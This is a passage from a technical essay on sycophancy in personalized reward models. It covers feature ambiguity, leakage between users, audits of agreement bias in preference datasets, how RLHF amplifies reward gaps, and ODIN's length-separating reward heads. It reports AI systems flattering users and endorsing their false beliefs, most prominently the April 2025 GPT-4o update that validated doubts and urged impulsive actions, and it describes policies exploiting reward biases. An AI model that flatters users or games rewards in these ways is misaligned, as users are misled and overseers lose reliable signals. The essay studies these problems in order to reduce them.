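w_s + w_a = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

w_s − w_a = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The solution is w_s ≈ 1.30 and w_a ≈ 0.90. Nora cares more about brevity than agreement, but given two answers of equal length, she would still pick the agreeing one about 71 percent of the time.

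A few crossed pairs among many ordinary ones give a less precise estimate of the agreement weight than the same number of pairs split evenly. With Nora's rates of choice, the usual large-sample formula implies that 100 pairs, five of them crossed, give about as precise an estimate of her agreement weight as 32 pairs split evenly between crossed and ordinary.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how this kind of correlation affects accuracy, using responses already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled pairs with an artificial reward that gave instruction following three times the weight of truthfulness, and built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, but accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell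 from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is not rare. They describe it as a statistical difficulty that enough data would overcome, but a few dozen choices from one user are unlikely to be enough.

If other users have judged crossed pairs, training on their choices can produce separate features for brevity and agreement, but Nora's weights on those features still have to come from her own pairs. A method that makes up for missing evidence about her by assuming she resembles the average user will give her the average user's preference for agreement.

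### Agreement with and without an agreement feature

In the worked example, the model had a feature that detects agreement. A real model can reward agreement through such a feature or through a user-specific weight on a position, and blocking one does not block the other.

An agreement feature compares the response with an opinion stated in the prompt. If Nora writes "Antibiotics cure colds, right?", a network can classify "yes" as agreement without any other information about her. Because all users share the feature, it also works on subjects she has never raised.

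Developers usually build reward models from language models, which seem to already represent agreement in a form that a reward model could use. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to sycophantic and genuine agreement. The two directions are nearly identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity drops below 0.2 in middle layers. A reward model could therefore learn to reward agreement in general, although the middle layers hold enough information to reward only genuine agreement.

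The other route, in which users have opposite weights on a position feature, is also plausible. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* that language models represent political perspectives linearly, with similar perspectives closer together. User weights also act on features linearly, so a reward model could easily use such an axis. Because the model has only a few dozen features, it is less likely to have one for antibiotics alone than a broad one, such as trust in mainstream medicine, which would help predict many more choices.

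Suppose Nora's weights are 0.5 on an agreement feature (1 if the response agrees with the opinion in the prompt, otherwise 0) and 0.4 on a position feature (+1 if the response endorses the antibiotic myth, −1 if it corrects it). When she states her belief in the myth, an endorsing answer scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 more than a correcting answer in the same style, and the model predicts that she will choose it with probability 0.79. If a developer removes the agreement feature, the difference shrinks to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, so the endorsing answer still scores higher.

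It favours the myth just as much when Nora asks neutrally whether antibiotics help with colds, since the position feature does not depend on her wording. For Omar, whose weight is −0.4, the probability is 0.31.

A developer who changes the opinion in the prompt but keeps Nora's weights will detect an agreement feature but miss a personal weight on a position. To detect that weight, the developer has to keep the prompt and replace Nora's weights with Omar's. A developer who only edits prompts could wrongly conclude that a model is belief-invariant.

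An experiment on language models, though not on reward models, suggests that a model trained on user feedback can adopt its audience's political positions and express them without any cue about who is asking. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one copy from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ, without identifying the user. The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41 percent of the questions, and the copies of Mistral-7B to 12 percent. In every run, the average difference went in the expected political direction.

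In a separate experiment, Törnberg and colleagues balanced the feedback and labelled the user in every training example as a Democrat or a Republican. Switching the label changed Mistral's answers on 19 to 24 percent of questions but Qwen's on only 3 to 4 percent. Qwen had shifted more towards its audience, yet it adapted less to the individual user. The researchers ran the label experiment only once per model, so the reversal could be a fluke, but it's a reason not to treat a low score on one kind of adaptation as evidence about the other.

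### Leakage between users

An answer's position on an issue can also affect the reward predicted for users who have never expressed a view on it. This can happen when tastes and opinions are correlated among the people who supplied the training data, whereas Nora's difficulty came from a correlation between features of the answers she saw.

As an invented illustration, suppose that the training users who like formal answers also favour a certain political position, and that each of them cares half as much about the position as about formality. One shared feature then fits them all:

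φ = formality + 0.5 · position

One term is 1 if the answer is formal, the other is 1 if it takes the position, and each is 0 otherwise. Splitting φ into two features would not predict these users' choices any better, so the training objective does not favour the split.

A new user, Lena, judges some pairs that differ only in formality. She picks the formal answer 88 percent of the time, and the system gives her a weight of 2. The method of Bose and colleagues, like most of these designs, keeps the shared features frozen for new users, so Lena's weight applies to a feature that mixes formality with the political position. When two answers are equally formal and only one takes that position, that one scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 more. The model predicts that she will prefer it with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, although none of the pairs she judged differed in politics.

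More pairs about formality only make the estimate of 2 more certain. If Lena starts rejecting the position, the system can respond only by lowering her weight on φ, which also makes the answers she gets less formal. To separate formality from the position, the developer has to retrain the shared features on data from people who like formality and dislike the position.

If Lena's tastes resemble those of the training users, the model is probably right that she favours the position, and the feature that mixes style with belief may even raise accuracy on held-out users. Since that accuracy is the usual measure of success, the leakage is hard to notice. But even when the model correctly guesses what Lena would like to hear, that is a poor reason to reward a response for saying it. If the guess is wrong, her preference for formal prose leads the model to reward political views that other users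 hold and she does not.

No result described here shows that formality and politics mix in this way in a real reward model, but there is evidence that preferences can spread from one political subject to another. Törnberg and colleagues removed every question on one of four broad areas, such as economic policy, from the training data and then tested the models on that area. The two copies of Qwen still disagreed on about 40 percent of the questions, and the political direction held in every run. The effect was less consistent in the other models, and in Mistral it was stable mainly on economic policy and welfare.

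### Why a feature called "style" may not be one

A developer might hope to inspect the shared features, keep those that measure style and delete the rest. The obstacle is the ambiguity that Shenfeld and colleagues noticed, in which mixing the features and adjusting the weights leaves every reward unchanged. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, spell out what follows for interpretation. Their method splits each user's weights into a part shared by the population and a personal part, and they also tested it on real preference data. It writes the reward as

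r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is a long list of numbers that a pretrained reward model computes from the prompt and response, each of the K columns of V defines one feature, and w_u contains the user's weights. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, and replace V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u. Since

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u

every reward stays the same for every user, and so does every predicted choice. The columns have changed, however. As Eldagla and colleagues point out, a suitable R can give a column any degree of similarity to a concept without altering a single prediction.

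Nora's weights of 1.30 on brevity and 0.90 on agreement show why this matters. Define two new features, s + a and s − a, and give them weights of 1.10 and 0.20. The reward is the same as before, because

1.10(s + a) + 0.20(s − a) = 1.30s + 0.90a

A developer who sees that s + a rises for shorter answers might label that feature "style" and delete the other feature as a nuisance. The reward would then be 1.10s + 1.10a, which gives agreement more weight than the original did.

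Restricting the weights only partly prevents this kind of mixing. A penalty on the squared length of the weight vectors still allows rotations, which leave that length unchanged. Bose et al. and Lee et al. both require non-negative weights that sum to 1, which excludes most mixtures. But if every user's weight on the first of two features lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a 70/30 blend of the features and a 30/70 blend would fit every user equally well, with weights that still satisfy the rule. The restriction therefore doesn't guarantee that each feature scores a distinct style.

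Sparsity is a more promising assumption. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that when many tasks share one representation, penalising each task's predictor for using many features can recover the separate underlying factors. If each user counts as a task, the assumption is that each person cares about only a few things. That seems reasonable for tastes in formatting but less so for agreement, because if nearly everybody likes being told they are right, a preference for agreement accompanies every other preference in the data. Even when the method recovers separate features, someone still has to work out what each one measures.

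*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) contains an older and better-known result on separating features, in a different setting. The paper examines whether a system can discover the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position, without labels. It proves that two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, while the distribution of the images stays exactly the same. A system therefore can't tell from the images alone which set of factors is right.

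"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports experiments with more than 12,000 models trained on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the experiments turned up no way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem does not apply directly to personalized reward models, because users' choices are a kind of label. It also does not prove that separation is impossible in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that researchers could exploit with well-chosen assumptions. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, and anyone who calls a reward feature "style" should do the same.

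Even with the rotation argument, a developer can tell whether a model rewards agreement, because all the rotated versions give the same score to the same response. The developer can measure how much Nora's reward rises when an answer switches to her side and its style stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities of this sort, which don't depend on R.

The ambiguity about Nora's weights is more serious, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) lead to different answers for her. Her weights can be wrong even when every feature is labelled perfectly. If the overall reward is right, features that nobody can name do no harm until someone edits them.

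### What supplies the missing information

Crossed pairs are the most direct remedy for uncertain weights, and a system that chooses its own questions, such as Shenfeld and colleagues' system, can look for them. If the table's three explanations for Nora's choices start out equally likely, another pair with a short, agreeing answer and a long, dissenting one yields no information, because all three predict the same choice. A pair that differs only in length yields about 0.09 bits on average, and a crossed pair about 0.31. But the system can select only from the answers it has, so if the policy rarely writes short corrections, someone has to produce them deliberately.

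Attribute labels give the reward model's features known meanings. A person or program records the length, position and agreement of each response, and the developer trains one output of the reward model to match each label, so the features can no longer be rotated. The labels don't determine Nora's weights, though. In the example that opened this section, the weights were undetermined even though both features had perfect labels.

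A third possibility is to ask users about single features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that users could explain their choices, and Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn the idea into a training method. They ask which of two items a person prefers overall and also which she prefers on each feature, such as colour or size. The training loss combines the two kinds of answer:

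loss = (1 − β) · loss on whole items + β · loss on single features

β sets the balance, and 0.5 worked best in the paper's experiments. The method also has people report which features mattered to their decision, and it treats any feature they leave out as irrelevant. It then creates extra training pairs by swapping the irrelevant features between the two items and keeping the original choice. If Nora said she picked an answer because it was short, the method would add a crossed pair that she never had to judge, in which a short, dissenting answer beats a long, agreeing one.

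The added pair is only as reliable as her explanation. Suppose her true weights are 1.30 for brevity and 0.90 for agreement, but she always gives length as her reason. She picks the short, agreeing answer 9 times in 10, so the short answer also wins 9 times in 10 in the synthetic pairs. The fitted weights are then 2.20 for brevity and 0 for agreement. The model now satisfies belief invariance, but it greatly overestimates her preference for brevity and may reward answers so short that they leave out the correction.

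Peng and colleagues tested the questions on 36 people choosing between mushrooms, with 12 people for each type of question. The full method learned more accurate rewards than simple comparisons did. Participants who also described what mattered reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration, although a modest increase could easily go undetected in groups of 12. A bigger limitation for Nora's case is that the researchers gave participants the scoring rule, so they knew exactly which features counted. Real users often can't explain their preferences, as Barreto and colleagues note, and few will volunteer that they liked an answer because it agreed with them. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one feature at a time is harder in text than with mushrooms.

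A robotics method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asks people narrower questions. It starts with a person's demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past somebody, and identifies the features the robot learned poorly from them. The robot then chooses comparisons that vary those features, tells the person to focus on them, and assumes in its calculations that she ignores everything else. In a user study, choosing better-targeted questions and telling people what to focus on each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best.

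The equivalent for Nora would be to ask her to compare two answers only on length. If she can do that, even a choice between a short answer that agrees with her and a long one that disagrees becomes informative, because the three explanations now give different probabilities that she will choose the short one (0.88, 0.73 and 0.50). If she can't help preferring the answer that says she is right, the model will treat that preference as a taste for brevity. Distance from a mug is probably easier to judge in isolation than the length of an answer that contradicts you. Showing her two answers that take the same position and differ only in length would be safer, because she wouldn't have to ignore whether they agree with her.

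## How far preference data and reward models favour agreement

Raters for the large public preference datasets chose between model answers that were not controlled to take the same position and differ only in length, so a preference for agreement could influence their choices along with everything else. Researchers have found this preference both in the choices and in reward models trained on such choices. It is fairly small on average but varies a great deal with who is judging and what the user is wrong about.

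### An early estimate

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) made an influential early estimate in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's writing style. One feature was which response better matched the user's stated or implied "preferences, biases, and beliefs".

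They fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much raters value that feature. This is the linear reward described earlier, except that the features have names and everybody shares one set of weights.

The regression predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, from 50 to 56 percent. The regression had separate terms for conciseness and matching the user's style, so a preference for familiar style shouldn't explain the effect of matching beliefs.

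Sharma and colleagues checked their regression in two ways. They refitted it six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and they dropped one feature at a time to see how much an unmeasured feature might distort the results for the others. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors throughout, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

The regression is less informative about sycophancy than it looks. The labelling question covers both beliefs and preferences, so a response counts as a match whether it respects a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe or endorses a user's error. Because the formula adds the features up, it also gives a single average effect of matching across true and false beliefs. Raters favoured truthful responses too, so when a user is wrong, an agreeing response is more likely to be preferred because it matches and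 less likely because it is false. The regression can't show whether raters weigh these two effects differently when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues studied those cases in a separate experiment with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers compared a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had no internet access and, unlike Nora, had not voiced the mistaken belief themselves.

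The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It usually scored explained corrections above endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 percent of the time. Endorsements scored higher than bare corrections, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure reflects detail as well as agreement, because the endorsements gave reasons and the bare corrections did not. It is still a problem for a user with Nora's tastes, because a reward model like this one puts very short corrections at a disadvantage.

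### An audit that separates valid from invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the preference data with the validity labels described earlier. A language model rated how each response treated each of the user's claims, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). In a test set of 299 responses, the model matched the human majority on whether agreement was inappropriate 92 percent of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the model marked the agreement as inappropriate and the majority did not.

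They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open platform. They split Community Alignment's four-way comparisons, made by annotators in five countries, into pairs. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column excludes ties and is calculated from the other columns.

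| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable response wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The HH-RLHF figures are similar in size to the six points in the earlier regression, although the audit doesn't control for truthfulness or tone. The gaps were in the same direction with two other graders, and Community Alignment's was again the smallest.

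Averages of this kind include a lot of warranted agreement, so the breakdown by type of claim is more useful. A selection of the gaps:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

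Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid factual claims. On invalid moral claims, a category that covers users' judgments of other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Some of these slices may contain as few as 100 pairs, the minimum for reporting one. With 100 pairs and the usual rate of ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points in Chatbot Arena and 11 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure and the difference between the two datasets would still be clearly positive, but the true value for Community Alignment, reported as −2.3, could easily be zero.

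Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for HH-RLHF. It is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, where the gap is larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The Chatbot Arena gap also rises from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas the HH-RLHF gap falls from 12.5 to 2.9.

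The datasets differ in their users, their topics and the models that wrote the responses, so the audit can't identify the cause of these contrasts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect the instructions matter. A Chatbot Arena voter picks whichever answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may treat the task as a question about values.

### How warranted agreement can teach flattery

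A reward model can learn to favour agreement even if raters never favour it for its own sake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues briefly suggest that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward validation for the right reason, but the model may still learn a broader association between agreement and reward.

Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of users' claims are true, and that raters pick the accurate answer 80 percent of the time whether or not it agrees with the user. The agreeing answer then wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of pairs. A reward model that can detect agreement but can't judge the facts will learn to score the agreeing answer ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05 higher. When a claim is false, the model will still predict that raters choose the agreeing answer 74 percent of the time, although they actually choose it 20 percent of the time.

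The shortcut would not help a reward model that could check every claim, so it should matter mainly on questions where the model cannot reliably tell what is true. Balancing the data also helps. If half the claims in the example were false, the agreeing answer would win exactly half the time and agreement would add nothing to the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which preference data is audited and reweighted by the validity of the claims.

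Fitting a reward model to one person doesn't remove the problem. If Nora is right about nine things in ten, the model could learn the same association from her picks, even if she accepted correction on the tenth as readily as the raters in the example. But the audit examined labels and didn't train a reward model on them, so it doesn't show how much this happens in practice.

### Reward gaps and what optimization does to them

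Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured reward models directly and worked out what their scores do to a policy. Let A(x, y) be 1 if response y agrees with a false view expressed in prompt x, and 0 if it corrects that view. With π_ref as the starting model, β as the price of drifting from it, and π* as the best policy under the training objective given earlier, they prove that

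E_π*[A] − E_π_ref[A] = Cov_π_ref(A, e^(r/β)) / E_π_ref[e^(r/β)]

(Their paper uses β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) The left side is the change in how often the policy agrees with the false view. The right side is positive exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the starting model's responses.

The proof starts from the earlier result that training reweights responses by e^(r/β). The new rate of agreement is therefore E[A · e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], gives a change of Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)].

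When the drift penalty is strong, the change is approximately

p(1 − p) · Δ / β

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement and Δ is the reward gap, the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never endorses the false view, so a model that is sure of its facts has little to amplify. If it does endorse the view now and then, the sign of the reward gap decides whether weak optimization makes it do so more or less often.

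A small reward gap can have a large effect on the trained model because the reward sits in an exponent. Raters who chose agreeing responses 56 percent of the time would produce a gap of ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24. Suppose that all agreeing responses score 0.24 more than all correcting ones, and that the starting model agrees with the false view 5 percent of the time. Training on the same mild preference raises this to about 6 percent with β = 1, 15 percent with β = 0.2, and 37 percent with β = 0.1.

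The change in agreement under best-of-n selection has a similar formula, n · Cov(A, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. With n = 40, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.68, one at the 95th has 0.14, and a median response has almost none. The change therefore depends mainly on how often agreement appears among the very best-scoring responses.

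For the same reason, a positive mean gap doesn't always mean that strong optimization will increase agreement. Suppose every agreeing response to a prompt scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, unusually good, scores 5. The mean gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favour of agreement, and weak optimization (β = 10) raises agreement slightly. Stronger optimization (β = 1) favours the excellent corrections so heavily that agreement falls. Similarly, a few brilliantly written endorsements can cause strong optimization to increase agreement even when the mean gap favours correction.

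#### What the measurements found

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added pressure from the user. In some, the user tentatively suggests an answer. In others, the user replies to the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

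The reward models gave corrections the higher mean reward on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 percent, responses that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

The two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their position. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user tends to produce an encouraging style, that reward models may favour that style in itself, and that the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from warmth. The experiment shows that a reward model will often score a flattering response above a correction, but not how much of the difference would remain if both had the same tone.

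They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled new responses from a different model, and used the reward model to select the best of n. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This is partly expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on responses deliberately written to agree with or correct the user, yet it predicted the direction of change in responses another model wrote without those instructions.

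This may help to explain some mixed results from Sharma and colleagues. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, sycophancy decreased both in adapting answers to a user's suggestion and in repeating a user's mistakes. If most prompts have a negative gap, selection can lower average sycophancy while raising it on the rest. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on their work. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so the reward can't be the only source.

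The audit's percentages also can't be read as reward gaps. Shapira and colleagues show that under the Bradley-Terry model the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose agreeing responses over correcting ones, and that a few responses that lose almost every comparison can shift this average a lot. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60 percent of the time and the tenth, which is grotesque flattery, wins 1 percent of the time, agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the reward gap is slightly negative, at about −0.09. A developer who wants to predict the effect of training should measure the reward model's scores as well as count the raters' choices.

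### When the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's view. They might also favour it because they share the view and pick the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues call this second tendency self-agreement, and it leads them to conjecture that reward models should be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers than when strangers do.

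Suppose one person in ten believes that antibiotics cure colds, and that believers choose the answer endorsing this belief 70 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 20 percent of the time. If strangers judge the answers to Nora's question, the endorsing answer wins 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −1.10. If the believers who ask such questions judge the answers themselves, it wins 70 percent of the time and the difference is +0.85, so the reward now favours endorsing the myth even though nobody's preferences have changed.

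Feedback for a personalized reward usually has this form, because the developer fits Nora's weights to her own judgments of answers to her own questions. If the model were trained on pooled judgments from strangers, the nine people who know better would outvote her. A personalized model is designed to prevent that, which is appropriate for her taste in length but not for facts such as the effect of antibiotics.

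Letting the system choose the questions, as Shenfeld and colleagues do for new users, would only partly break the link. A neutral question contains no opinion for a response to agree with, so Nora's choices between responses couldn't directly train an agreement feature. But she would still tend to pick the response she believes, and her weights could come to reflect a preference for one position.

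The existing data are only weak evidence about the conjecture. Among the slices the audit selected, the largest gap comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. But HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and its crowdworkers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests, which makes the comparison less clear. Sharma and colleagues had independent raters judge the misconceptions and expected this to make the feedback more reliable, but they did not compare those raters with people who held the misconceptions.

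Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and it still appears to be untested. A direct test wouldn't be complicated. Researchers could collect prompts from people who hold known misconceptions, have both those people and strangers judge the same pairs of answers, and train one reward model on each set of judgments. Until then, the conjecture is only a plausible reason for concern about personalized rewards.

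### User feedback as a reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong involved a deployed assistant rather than a reward model tested on its own. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

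The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Thumbs ratings generally come from the person who wrote the prompt, so the episode fits the conjecture about self-judged prompts, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The ratings also fed a reward shared by all users, not one fitted to each person. A personalized reward might do less damage if it confined flattery to people who reward it, or more if it fitted the flattery to each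 person's beliefs.

OpenAI's testing didn't prevent the release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in it. Accuracy on held-out choices, the usual test of a personalized reward model, has the same weakness if Nora tends to choose responses that tell her she is right.

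## Separate reward components for style and substance

If a reward model's single score mixes brevity, warmth, accuracy and agreement, the obvious remedy is to split it into several outputs, called reward heads, that each score one aspect of a response. The developer can then choose which heads to use when training the policy. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-headed reward model to stop assistants from padding their answers. It did not address personalization, but it is the clearest starting point for a reward that separates style from substance.

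### How ODIN separates length from quality

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. A reward model trained on their ratings learns this preference, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. An ordinary reward model is a language model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies h by a vector of weights to get a score. ODIN uses two weight vectors, so the same h gives a quality reward, r_Q = W_Q · h, and a length reward, r_L = W_L · h.

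The training objective has three parts. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, applied to the sum of the two heads:

L_R = −log σ( r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one she rejected. This loss makes the heads explain the choices jointly, but it leaves open which head explains what. A length term settles that:

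L_L = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

ρ is the Pearson correlation, computed over a batch of training responses, and length is the number of tokens. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward tracks it perfectly.

The last part is an orthogonality term, L_O = |W_Q · W_L|, which pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle so that the heads read different directions in h. Setting W_Q to zero would satisfy both added terms and leave no quality reward at all, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weight vectors to prevent it. The full loss is

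L_R + λ_L · L_L(chosen responses) + λ_L · L_L(rejected responses) + λ_O · L_O

and setting both λs to 1 worked without much tuning.

After training the reward model, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone. The length head is still useful during training because it captures the raters' preference for length. Without it, the quality head could not both predict the raters' choices and ignore length.

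The method needs a label for every head but one. Chen and colleagues take this requirement from Locatello and colleagues' proof that unlabelled factors cannot be recovered without further assumptions. Length is about the easiest factor to label, since a program can count tokens. The head without a label is "quality", which means whatever else helps to predict the choices.

### How well the separation worked

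Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written and human-rated conversations. On held-out responses, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. Its Kendall rank correlation with length was 0.008, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent, even though people had chosen the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs, which favored models that relied on length.

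The results look less impressive when the pairs are split by length. When people preferred the shorter response, ODIN scored it higher 45.4 percent of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3 percent but worse than chance. When they preferred the longer response, ODIN scored it higher 82.4 percent of the time. These figures imply that, across all pairs, ODIN scored the longer response higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model.

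A reward can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. This is probably because the length term measures the correlation separately among the chosen and the rejected responses in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. A policy, however, earns its reward by finding the best answer to one prompt.

The results on trained policies are more convincing. Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length, because GPT-4, their main judge, also tends to favour long answers. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on ODIN's quality head beat those trained on the ordinary reward under two reinforcement learning algorithms, even though the ordinary runs used length penalties, reward clipping and a larger search over settings. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three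 matched lengths, though they saw only 60 prompts per comparison.

Later work has mostly criticized the assumption that reward is linear in length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that an ordinary model's reward rises almost linearly with length for short responses, then flattens, and in some cases dips for very long ones. They train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then make the reward model uncorrelated with that prediction. They report more even accuracy across the two kinds of pair than with ODIN. They also describe ALBM, a 2025 successor to ODIN that adds a prompt analyser to reweight the reward for each prompt, a step towards adjusting for length rather than removing it.

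A more basic criticism is that removing one bias may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy. Chen and colleagues checked that scores on general benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, did not fall, but they left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. It is therefore unknown whether ODIN makes a policy more or less likely to agree with its users.

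### A version for one user

For a personalized reward, length becomes something to keep and agreement something to exclude. The natural design is

r_u(x, y) = q(x, y) + w_u · s(x, y)

where q is a quality head shared by all users, s is a list of style heads for such things as length and formality, and w_u holds user u's weights on those style heads. Nobody has published a system that follows this formula with style heads alone. It is a construction, useful for working out what restricting the user weights would achieve.

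To add Nora, the developer freezes q and s and fits only her weights:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( q(x, y) − q(x, y′) + w_u · [s(x, y) − s(x, y′)] )

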